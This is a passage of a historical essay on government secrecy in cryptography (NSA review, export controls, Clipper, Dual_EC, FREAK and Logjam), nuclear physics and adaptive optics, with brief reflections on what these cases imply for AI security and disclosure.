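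This gave the NSA early warning only if it could recognise an important proposal. It had approved the NSF grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, an internal NSA historian complained that the proposal's wording was so general that "the Agency did not spot the threat".

In 1980 the NSA offered to fund a project by Adleman, Rivest's partner on RSA, in place of the NSF. Adleman refused because he feared the agency would classify his results. The NSF funded the work on condition that he report anything that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The NSA probably had more influence over military funders, and Inman got the Office of Naval Research to agree to coordinate its grants with the agency. The effect of this influence is hard to measure because funders often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal.

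### Voluntary review

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director, and in January 1979 he made his case in a public speech. He admitted that, as far as he knew, no law limited the publication of private cryptographic research inside the United States. He wanted a narrow restriction on "a central core of critical cryptologic information". The government would bear the burden of proof, a court would provide review, and anyone who lost money would be compensated.

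He modelled his proposed bill on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Congress did not want to extend that idea to cryptography, and the NSA's internal history describes the bill as "dead on arrival".

The Justice Department had also told the White House in May 1978 that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The department thought a carefully drafted system of review before publication might be constitutional. Inman disagreed with the opinion, and the government kept it from the public until a House subcommittee released it in 1980.

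That year the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge for themselves how much secrecy the NSA needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary system:

1. Authors send a paper to the NSA when they submit it to a journal.
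2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains any changes or delays it wants, as far as secrecy allows.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author may still ignore the result and publish.

Davida, a member, dissented. He thought a voluntary system could become compulsory, and that nobody could separate basic research in cryptography from its applications.

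Wallerstein found that by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. By 1984 it had reviewed about 200 in total, according to *Major Trends in Policy Development*, a chapter of a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The NSA had challenged nine of them, and authors changed six and withdrew three.

So fewer than one paper in 20 met any objection. Open research may have posed little danger, but these figures leave out papers that authors never sent to the NSA. The agency itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The arrangement lasted about a decade and then, by Inman's account, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. It was workable at first because only a few dozen researchers worked in the field, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and because the NSA had the expertise to judge them. Wallerstein doubted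 that other sciences could easily copy the arrangement.

### Classified or free

By then the argument had spread beyond cryptography. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a meeting of optical engineers. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that security through secrecy would eventually weaken American technology. It recommended contract restrictions only for the few grey areas that could not be fully open.

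President Reagan went further in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. Under this directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government must classify the work. Agencies have to consider whether to classify it before they award a grant, so a professor should know from the start whether the work is secret. This removes the category that had troubled Davida, unclassified research that he might still go to prison for discussing.

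However, the directive allows other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. statutes", which include the export-control laws that had started much of the dispute. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the directive therefore failed to settle the dispute.

### Encryption as a munition

American export rules listed cryptographic devices alongside weapons, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. Even devices using DES, a cipher the government itself had published, needed one. The rules affected few people in the 1970s. Exports of cryptographic devices came to $1.8 million in fiscal year 1979, and almost all of the previous year's exports were voice scramblers.

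Personal computers and the internet changed that, because software companies wanted to sell products with encryption all over the world. In June 1992 the NSA told a Houston journalist that it approved more than 90% of the cryptographic exports referred to it. It also said it knew of no American company that the rules had stopped from using encryption for itself (Abernathy 1992, *The NSA Papers*). Both statements may be true, but the approval rate doesn't show how many products companies weakened before applying or never built.

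The NSA was negotiating with software publishers at the time, and later that year they agreed that software could get quick approval if it used either of two ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. If the software used RSA to exchange those keys, the RSA numbers could have at most 512 bits, or about 155 digits.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, 65,536 times fewer than a DES key. Such a key could stop a competitor for a while, but not a government. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez recovered a 40-bit key from a session of Netscape's web browser in eight days, mostly using idle workstations. Netscape sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States but only the 40-bit version abroad.

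Individuals could ignore such limits more easily than companies. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with strong keys, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether he had illegally exported a munition. *From PGP to Mythos* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) recounts that Zimmermann responded by publishing PGP's source code as a book. The government allowed printed books to be exported, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

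In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a cryptography textbook containing printed source code, but refused him permission to export a disk with the same code. The restriction slowed copying, since typing in the code from the book would take hours, but it could hardly stop a foreign intelligence service with a scanner.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise that would give telephones strong encryption but let the police decrypt calls. The system was called key escrow because government agencies would hold copies of the keys. It depended on the Clipper chip, which was meant to work as follows.

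1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a secret key. It split the key into two parts, useless on their own, and deposited them with two government agencies.
2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a fresh 80-bit key and encrypted the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA and kept secret.
3. Before the conversation began, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, which it had encrypted with its own secret key. It then encrypted the whole block with another key, common to all Clipper chips.
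4. Police with a wiretap warrant used the common key to read the serial number, collected the two parts of that chip's secret key from the agencies, and recovered the key for the call.

The administration kept the chip voluntary, hoping that government orders would lower its price and that permission to export Clipper phones would attract manufacturers. But foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. Since Skipjack was secret, companies also had to buy special hardware, while anyone could download PGP for free. Civil-liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed the plan, and in 1994 a researcher showed that users could defeat the part that gave the police access. Few people bought the phones, and by 1996 the government had given up on the chip.

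If a back door is voluntary, the criminals it is meant to catch can use other encryption. The administration could have responded by banning such encryption inside the United States, but it never did.

### Code as speech, and the retreat

Meanwhile, researchers were challenging the export rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written a program called Snuffle, which turned a hash function into a cipher. Hash functions needed no munitions licence, but the State Department told him he would need one to publish his program. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code is a language programmers use to exchange ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it violated the constitutional right to free speech. The government replied that it was regulating what code does when run, not the ideas it expresses.

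A federal judge sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The court then withdrew its decision to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed the rules before those judges could decide.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law, and he challenged the export rules in court. He lost at first, but in April 2000 another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. It sent his case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were lawful. The courts therefore put a lot of pressure on the government but never issued a final ruling striking down the controls.

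The government had been retreating since late 1996, when President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. It was still pursuing the idea behind Clipper, however, and for two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries after a single technical review. It also let programmers put open-source encryption online if they notified the government.

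### Did the controls fail?

In June 2026, after the US government had restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Franceschi-Bicchierai called the attempt to contain PGP perhaps the most spectacular failure of export controls in history. There is a lot of evidence that the ideas had already spread too far to contain. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign governments and careful criminals could therefore get strong encryption if they wanted it.

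Most people, however, use whatever comes with their software. Someone in Paris who downloaded Netscape in 1996 got 40-bit encryption, even if mathematicians in the same city knew how to do better. On this reading, the controls succeeded because they kept strong encryption out of mass-market products for about a decade, though they were never going to keep the mathematics secret. This fits what Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs, that DES was meant to protect people and companies against their competitors, but not against a country making a dedicated effort to break the codes.

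A decade seems a slight overestimate of the delay. The limits on mass-market software lasted less than eight years, from the 40-bit deal in 1992 to the liberalisation in January 2000. Web browsers became a commercial product only in 1994, so their delay was at most five or six years.

Weak demand, as well as the controls, contributed to the delay. Inman recalled that foreigners encrypted far less of their traffic than the NSA had expected, because "there was no demand" outside governments. Even with the limits gone, most web pages loaded without encryption until about 2017. But demand depends on how easy encryption is to use. When WhatsApp turned on strong encryption for all its users in 2016, a billion people got it without asking for it. The controls had discouraged American companies from building strong encryption into the first mass internet products in the same way.

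The evidence therefore better supports the view that the controls caused a delay, as long as the claim is limited to ordinary products and a period of five to eight years. It is much harder to judge whether the delay was worth it, because the intelligence that the agencies gathered from weakly encrypted messages is still secret.

Officials disagreed about where the national interest lay. In the late 1970s the Defense and Commerce Departments failed to write a joint policy on cryptography, because Defense wanted to keep the controls and Commerce wanted to minimise them. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reports that the NSA and the FBI were still publicly arguing for limits on exported encryption in 1997, against Microsoft and other companies. But *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) records that the NSA came to support looser rules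 in the late 1990s. By 2014 Inman had changed his mind too. He was more worried about thefts such as the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, and said he would now ask how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to protect American companies.

### The weak keys that stayed behind

The controls also weakened internet security long after the government lifted them. In the 1990s, web servers had to work with both American browsers and the weaker export versions, so engineers built "export-grade" encryption options into the standard for secure connections. Many servers still accepted these options in 2015, when researchers found two ways to exploit them.

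FREAK, announced in March 2015, was an attack on export-grade RSA. An attacker sitting between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message so that it asked for weak encryption, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. Several major browsers had a bug that made them accept this key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker then had to factor the 512-bit number, which by 2015 took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused their weak key for days or longer, so factoring one key could expose many connections. At first more than a third of servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's public website.

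Logjam, published two months later by David Adrian and colleagues, attacked the key exchange that Williamson, and separately Diffie and Hellman, found in the 1970s. Here the weakness was in the connection standard itself, which let an attacker switch both sides to a 512-bit prime without the browser detecting it. Most of the computation needed to break the exchange depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computation on that prime, the team could break a connection in about a minute. They could therefore attack 7% of the million most popular websites that offered secure connections, 15 years after the United States stopped requiring weak keys.

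## Did secrecy make cryptography safer or less safe?

In most documented cases, secrecy made cryptography less safe because it hid errors from people who would have found and reported them. The main exceptions are DES and Skipjack, two ciphers whose designers worked in secret and did the job well. These cases are a fair test of whether a closed group of experts can catch its own mistakes, as the staff of a secret AI programme would have to.

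### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. According to the one now called Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy steals it, so that only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated the principle, saying that designers should assume the enemy knows the system.

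Part of the reasoning is practical. An army has to put its cipher system into thousands of machines and manuals, and the enemy will eventually capture one. Replacing the whole system then takes years, while changing a key takes minutes.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, also argue that designers who rely on hiding a system's design get a false sense of security and lose the help of outsiders who would have spotted their mistakes. They concede that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since attackers first have to work out how it functions. Schneier has pointed out that publishing code improves security only if people study it and the developers promptly fix the flaws found.

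### The Clipper checksum

In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories defeated the Clipper chip's police access. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA gave him a card containing a closely related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. The government had classified the cipher and the checksum formula, but he did not need to know either.

The police could recover the key for a call from a 128-bit block of data, which included a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block. It did not know the sender's serial number or secret key, so it could test only the checksum, which depended on the key for the call.

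A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random block passes about once in 65,536 tries. A cheating user could test random blocks on his own chip until it accepted one, then send that block instead of the real one. The other phone would accept it too, and the police would recover only nonsense. At 25 tries a second, finding such a block takes about 44 minutes on average. Each extra bit doubles the average number of tries, so with a 32-bit checksum the search would take more than five years at the same speed.

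NIST (1994) replied that government researchers had known about the weakness and accepted it because exploiting it took substantial time and trouble. That may well be true, since the designers knew how short their checksum was, though it was also a convenient answer after a front-page story in the New York Times. If so, closed review found the flaw, but the public learned of it only from an outsider. Blaze adds that the NSA designed the system in a hurry after learning that AT&T planned to sell a phone encryption device without a back door. He also doubts that Clipper would have succeeded with a better checksum.

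### Two ciphers that secret experts got right

DES is the best evidence that secret expertise made cryptography safer. IBM's designers, with the NSA's knowledge, made it resist differential cryptanalysis some 16 years before open researchers worked out that attack. IBM and the NSA kept the attack secret, so a purely open design process in the 1970s could not have tested for it.

The length of the DES key is evidence that secrecy made cryptography less safe. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key. Diffie and Hellman objected at the time that 56 bits were too few, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days. Experts working in secret had weakened the key, which anyone could evaluate, even though they had strengthened the part of the cipher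 that outsiders could not evaluate.

Skipjack, the cipher inside Clipper, had an 80-bit key and 32 rounds of scrambling. In 1993 five well-known cryptographers from outside the NSA reviewed it in secret, concentrating on how the agency had designed and evaluated it. The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. The next day Biham, Biryukov and colleagues reported in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998) that several hours' work had given them a way to break a 16-round version faster than by trying every key. They suspected that the cipher did not have a large margin of safety.

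Within a year three of them had an attack on 31 of the 32 rounds, which Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, describe in full. Ordinary differential cryptanalysis relies on likely differences between two messages, but this attack uses one that can never occur:

1. Skipjack treats each block as four words of 16 bits. The attacker considers two messages that differ only in the second word when they enter round 5.
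2. Working forwards, the fourth words of the two messages must still be identical after round 16.
3. Suppose that the messages differ only in the first word after round 28. Working backwards, their fourth words must then have been different after round 16.
4. Both cannot be true, so no key can turn the first pattern into the second. The attacker tests possible keys against real message pairs and throws out every key that would imply this impossible result.

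The method takes about 2^78 steps against 31 rounds, a quarter of the 2^80 needed to try every key but still far beyond any computer of the time. Against all 32 rounds, it is slower than trying every key, because ruling out a key takes about 2,000 times as much work as listing it.

The same researchers found that after removing just three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations, which combine strings of bits, they could break the weakened cipher in seconds on a personal computer. Perhaps the NSA understood the cipher well enough to include only what was needed, or perhaps it left a smaller safety margin than an open designer would have dared. In either case, five years of secrecy had not concealed a fatal error in Skipjack.

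### A generator with a hidden key

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. It usually gets them from a generator, a formula that stretches a little true randomness into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. The NSA designed a generator called Dual_EC, and NIST made it a US standard in June 2006. Dual_EC used two public constants, P and Q, and the standard did not explain where Q came from.

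The real constants are points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number is practically impossible. Ordinary powers can illustrate the trick if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. Suppose P is 8 and Q is 2. The designer knows the secret link between them, 8 = 2^3.

1. The generator holds a secret number, say 7. It outputs Q to that power: 2^7 leaves remainder 7.
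2. It computes its next secret number from P in the same way: 8^7 leaves remainder 2.
3. A spy who knows the link takes the output, 7, and raises it to the power 3. The remainder of 7^3 is 2, so the spy has the generator's next secret number and can predict everything that follows.

Anyone could find the link between numbers this small, but with the real constants only someone who had chosen them could know it. Dual_EC dropped 16 bits from each 256-bit output, so a spy had only 65,536 possibilities to check, the same number as in the Clipper attack. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, Shumow and Ferguson used their own constants and found that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's secret number every time.

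Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this result at a conference in August 2007. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and pointed out that nobody outside knew how Q had been chosen. John Kelsey of NIST had already asked a collaborator where Q came from in October 2004, according to emails quoted in *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015). The collaborator replied that Q was in essence a public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing Q and had forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said that he had missed the significance of this. In one draft he had written that he was at the limit of his competence and had asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys", so NIST was relying on the NSA to review its own design.

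Open review was better at finding the flaw in Dual_EC than at getting rid of it. Academics had shown that the generator's output was biased before the standard came out, and the public warning about a back door came 14 months after. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept Dual_EC in the standard. Dozens of commercial software libraries offered it, although cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use such a slow and suspect generator. RSA Security made it the default in one of its products, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so. NIST withdrew its recommendation only in September 2013, after newspapers published reports based on Edward Snowden's documents.

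By then someone else had taken over a copy of the back door. In 2008 Juniper Networks had added Dual_EC to its NetScreen devices, which organisations including the US government used to encrypt traffic between networks. Juniper chose its own Q and meant to run the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the pattern. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. An accredited laboratory certified the product without noticing the error.

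In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with one whose secret link they presumably knew. This would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic for about three years. The numbers looked as random as before, so testing them could not have exposed the change. Juniper found the altered code in an internal review in 2015, which counts in favour of closed review, but its first repair only restored the old Q. Outsiders then discovered the programming error, though Checkoway and colleagues admit that several experienced researchers had looked for it and missed it.

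### One agency, two jobs

The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones. When its staff find a flaw in something that both Americans and its foreign targets use, they can report it, which protects Americans, or keep it secret, which helps the agency spy. The agency uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that supposedly only it can exploit. The compromise of Juniper's products showed how easily that condition can fail.

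A more damaging example is EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in their file sharing. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, which it had obtained from the NSA by unknown means. In May the WannaCry worm used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers, where it encrypted files and demanded payment. The worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

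The NSA's silence was only part of the cause, because the victims had not installed a patch released two months earlier. But an earlier warning would have given them years instead of weeks to protect their systems. The agency also failed to keep the flaw secret, which it had assumed it could do when it judged the flaw worth keeping.

Because of this record, experts distrusted the NSA even when it published everything. In 2013 it released two ciphers for small, cheap devices, Simon and Speck, and in 2014 the United States proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Reuters article *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reported that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The NSA said it knew of no technique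 that would let it or anyone else exploit them. It agreed to drop all but the strongest versions, and in April 2018 ISO's committee rejected those too.

Nobody had publicly broken Simon or Speck. Dual_EC was the obvious reason for the suspicion, and *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* (Ashur and Luykx) begins with it. The experts also had a technical reason for caution. Kerckhoffs's principle lets everyone examine a design, but outsiders can test it only against attacks they know. The designers of DES had used secret knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to strengthen it, and other designers could just as well use similar knowledge to hide a weakness.

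Despite the rejection, ISO published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different ISO committee handles those standards, and ISO/IEC confirmed the one for Simon in 2024.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The conflict of interest applies directly to AI, since the NSA now helps to test AI models for the US government. Hall and colleagues draw three lessons from computer security. First, developers should state precisely which failures their safeguards do not cover. AI researchers have so far done this less thoroughly than they have described what the safeguards do. Second, developers should welcome outsiders who look for flaws, and should agree on a procedure in which the finder warns the developer privately and publishes later. Third, ordinary users need testing and certification they can trust,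 because they cannot judge the technology themselves.

Hall and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary for robust AI, though they do not ask developers to disclose every detail. They point out that many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage research that would find flaws, much as software companies once threatened people who reported bugs. Their case rests on a consensus among security researchers that they describe as partly folklore, with few written records. The history of Clipper and Dual_EC supports their case better than Skipjack's does.

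They also describe where the comparison fails. A cipher's design is separate from the private data that passes through it, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be illegal to publish. A flaw that makes a model reveal this data affects the people it describes as well as the developer, so it is less clear whom a researcher should warn. Publishing the measure that a model is trained to maximise can also make that measure easier to game.

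Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to apply to AI. The owner of a cipher can publish everything except a short key, and can replace the key if it leaks. An AI model has no such small secret. Its weights contain the whole capability, and the owner cannot recall a stolen copy.

Another difficulty is that flaws in AI models, like weaknesses in the human body, are hard to fix even after someone has found them, whereas a software company can usually fix a bug and send out the repair. Publishing a flaw in a model may therefore help attackers for much longer than publishing a software bug. Hall and colleagues report that the AI researcher Sam Marks, citing Jeff Kaufman's comparison of security cultures, argues on these grounds that biosecurity may be a better model for AI than computer security. They also acknowledge that computer security has no counterpart to the fear of spreading a technology that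 could cause human extinction, so the record of cryptography offers little guidance on whether to release a model that dangerous.

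## What happened in nuclear physics, optics, stealth aircraft and biology?

A cryptographer can use a new idea almost at once, but atomic bombs, stealth aircraft, biological weapons and the lasers that sharpen telescope images needed materials, factories or years of testing as well as ideas. In these fields an idea usually spread long before the finished product did, so a secret programme could stay ahead of people who understood its science.

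### The papers physicists withheld

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. They published the result, and laboratories in several countries repeated it within weeks. If each split also released neutrons that could split other nuclei, a chain reaction might follow, which could drive a power station or a bomb. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how scientists and the press reacted, describes the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939.

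The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of one that would work. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission, and he asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University not to publish such work. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and believed scientists had a duty to publish.

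In March 1939 the Columbia physicists found that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into the rest of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to delay publishing them. A team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot had meanwhile published the same discovery. Szilard argued that it was still worth hiding the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether the reaction can sustain itself. He and his friends proposed that authors send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit, and that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would go on exchanging manuscripts.

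Leading British physicists agreed, as did several American laboratories, but Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to the proposal, which came in a telegram from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected copies circulating in four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. In April the French published their figure for the number of neutrons, and later that month the German chemist Paul Harteck wrote to his country's War Office about the prospect of a nuclear explosive.

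The second attempt worked. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the US government released days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Editors sent Breit any doubtful papers on fission, and he passed them to a small group that advised whether to print them. Compliance was voluntary, but Europe was now at war, the plan needed the cooperation of only a few American editors, and it no longer depended on the French, whose country fell that June. In 1946 the *Physical Review* printed the papers it had held back, and their authors got their credit (APS News, 2024).

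The committee started just in time. Weart lists three discoveries from the spring of 1940 that stayed out of print: carbon can slow neutrons enough for a reactor to work, a reactor can make plutonium, and enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 can be separated for a bomb. The second led to the Nagasaki bomb and the third to the Hiroshima bomb. German physicists got a wrong answer when they measured carbon because their material was impure, so they turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's unpublished measurement would have shown them their mistake. Some historians think withholding it made little difference, because German army scientists understood the problem and judged pure carbon too expensive.

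The Americans' silence about fission was also evidence that they had a secret project. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits on its own, and hardly anyone abroad responded. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh and found that the leading Americans had stopped publishing on fission. He rightly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported a bomb project, so his letter may not have changed much.

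### How long the bomb stayed American

Until late 1941 the American effort was tiny. The Smyth Report puts all the research contracts approved by that November at about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million. The Manhattan Project that followed cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. In its most expensive year it took about 0.4% of American GDP. About four-fifths of the money went on plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium, and a few per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs.

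The project stayed out of the newspapers, but Soviet intelligence learned a great deal about it. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately passed on descriptions of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Historians usually credit the spies with saving the Soviet Union one or two years, though it still had to find uranium and build its own reactors.

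Some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the bomb's design, but Britain did not test its first bomb until October 1952, more than seven years after the Americans. How soon a country got the bomb seems to have depended more on how hard its government pushed to build the plants than on when it learned the secret.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI project with security as tight as that of Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas, according to Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Rival teams would then be close behind, and the leader would have little time for safety work. This is a fair reading of how the ideas leaked, but the Americans kept their monopoly on the bomb for four years after the leaks. An AI developer whose rivals lacked chips might also keep a lead after its methods leaked.

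### Bomb designs from the library

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists expected other countries to catch up. According to the CERN Courier, some at the University of Chicago tried to persuade policymakers that the ideas could not stay secret and that many nations could make bombs if they had the fissionable material. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, who had not worked on the bomb, tried to work out how it functioned. Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012) describes how they started from the official history, extrapolated where they could, and wrote up their seminars as a book. The War Department objected, and the book did not come out until 1948.

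In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, began a more systematic test of how easily the next country, the "nth", could design a bomb using only unclassified information. For this Nth Country Experiment, the laboratory gave three physicists, Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden, the same task. All had recent doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

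They rejected the Hiroshima bomb's design as too easy and chose the plutonium type, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal from all sides. When they needed an experiment, they described it on paper, and the laboratory's weapon designers told them how it would have turned out. According to a State Department notice published by the National Security Archive, they had a workable design after about three years of part-time work. If built, the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, according to interviews with the participants cited in the Archive's 2003 account. When the government partly declassified the final report in 1995, it withheld the entire list of publications the three had read, although every publication on it was public.

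Wellerstein (2012), in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment*, doubts that anyone could have been very confident in the design, though he calls this a hunch. His stronger point is that drawing a bomb is easy compared with producing the fissile material, casting the explosives and assembling the bomb safely. Experts also answered the three physicists' questions about experiments, which is help a real newcomer would lack. Still, the project shows that by the mid-1960s secrecy about the basic design offered little protection.

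In 1979 the government took *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, to court under the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, on which Admiral Inman modelled his cryptography bill. The magazine's reporter Howard Morland had pieced together the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge barred the magazine from printing his article. While the magazine was appealing, other amateurs worked out similar accounts, and in September a newspaper in Madison printed one by the programmer Charles Hansen. The government then dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November. No higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

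By 1979 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs, so the injunction could at most have slowed a country that didn't have one. The lawsuit may have helped such a country more than it hindered it, because officials had to admit that Morland's guess was accurate in order to suppress it. Until they sued, a foreign reader had no way of knowing whether he was right.

### Optics: making artificial stars

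Telescopes on the ground give blurred images because air of varying temperature bends starlight unevenly. In 1953 the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed correcting this with adaptive optics, in which a sensor measures the distortion in the light of a bright "guide star" and a flexible mirror changes shape to cancel it. The mirror must adjust as the air changes, every few milliseconds, and the guide star must appear close to the object under study. At a visible wavelength of 500 nanometres, less than 1% of the sky has a suitable star, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992).

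The US military wanted sharp pictures of satellites and a way to aim laser weapons through the atmosphere. In 1981 Julius Feinleib, who worked for a company in Massachusetts, suggested in a classified proposal that a laser could make an artificial star anywhere in the sky. Air molecules 4 to 10 km up scatter some of the laser light back to the telescope, which uses it as a guide. The main drawback is that light from such a low source spreads out on its way down, so it passes through somewhat different air from the starlight. A higher artificial star reduces this error, but raising it from 10 to 20 km takes 16 times as much laser power.

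A year later the physicist Will Happer proposed a better method in another classified report. A natural layer of sodium atoms lies between 90 and 100 km up, and the atoms glow when a laser tuned to 589 nanometres hits them. At that height, a beacon made this way can be more than 10,000 times brighter than one that relies on ordinary scattering. Some people at the 1982 meeting where he presented the idea said they were sorry they couldn't tell astronomers about it.

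An Air Force team under Robert Fugate tested the lower type of beacon in 1983, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested the sodium type in December 1984. Both tests only measured the distortion. In August 1988 the Lincoln Laboratory team used a laser beacon to correct a telescope's image for the first time, and in February 1989 Fugate's team did so continuously.

Open researchers had the idea by then. Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, at an observatory in France, published it in 1985, and *Laser guide star adaptive optics*, a later review, credits them and Happer with proposing it independently. In 1987 Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner of the University of Illinois began to repeat the military experiments without knowing it. Fugate and others then pushed for declassification, partly so that taxpayers would not pay for the same research twice. It helped that the Cold War was ending and the government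 had cancelled the laser-weapon programme that included much of the work. Even so, officials took about a year to agree on what they could release.

In May 1991 Fugate told nearly 400 astronomers in Seattle that laser guide stars worked, and showed them a double star that was invisible in the uncorrected image. Duffner's *Revolutionary Imaging*, an Air Force history, describes the audience as dumbstruck by how much the military had already done.

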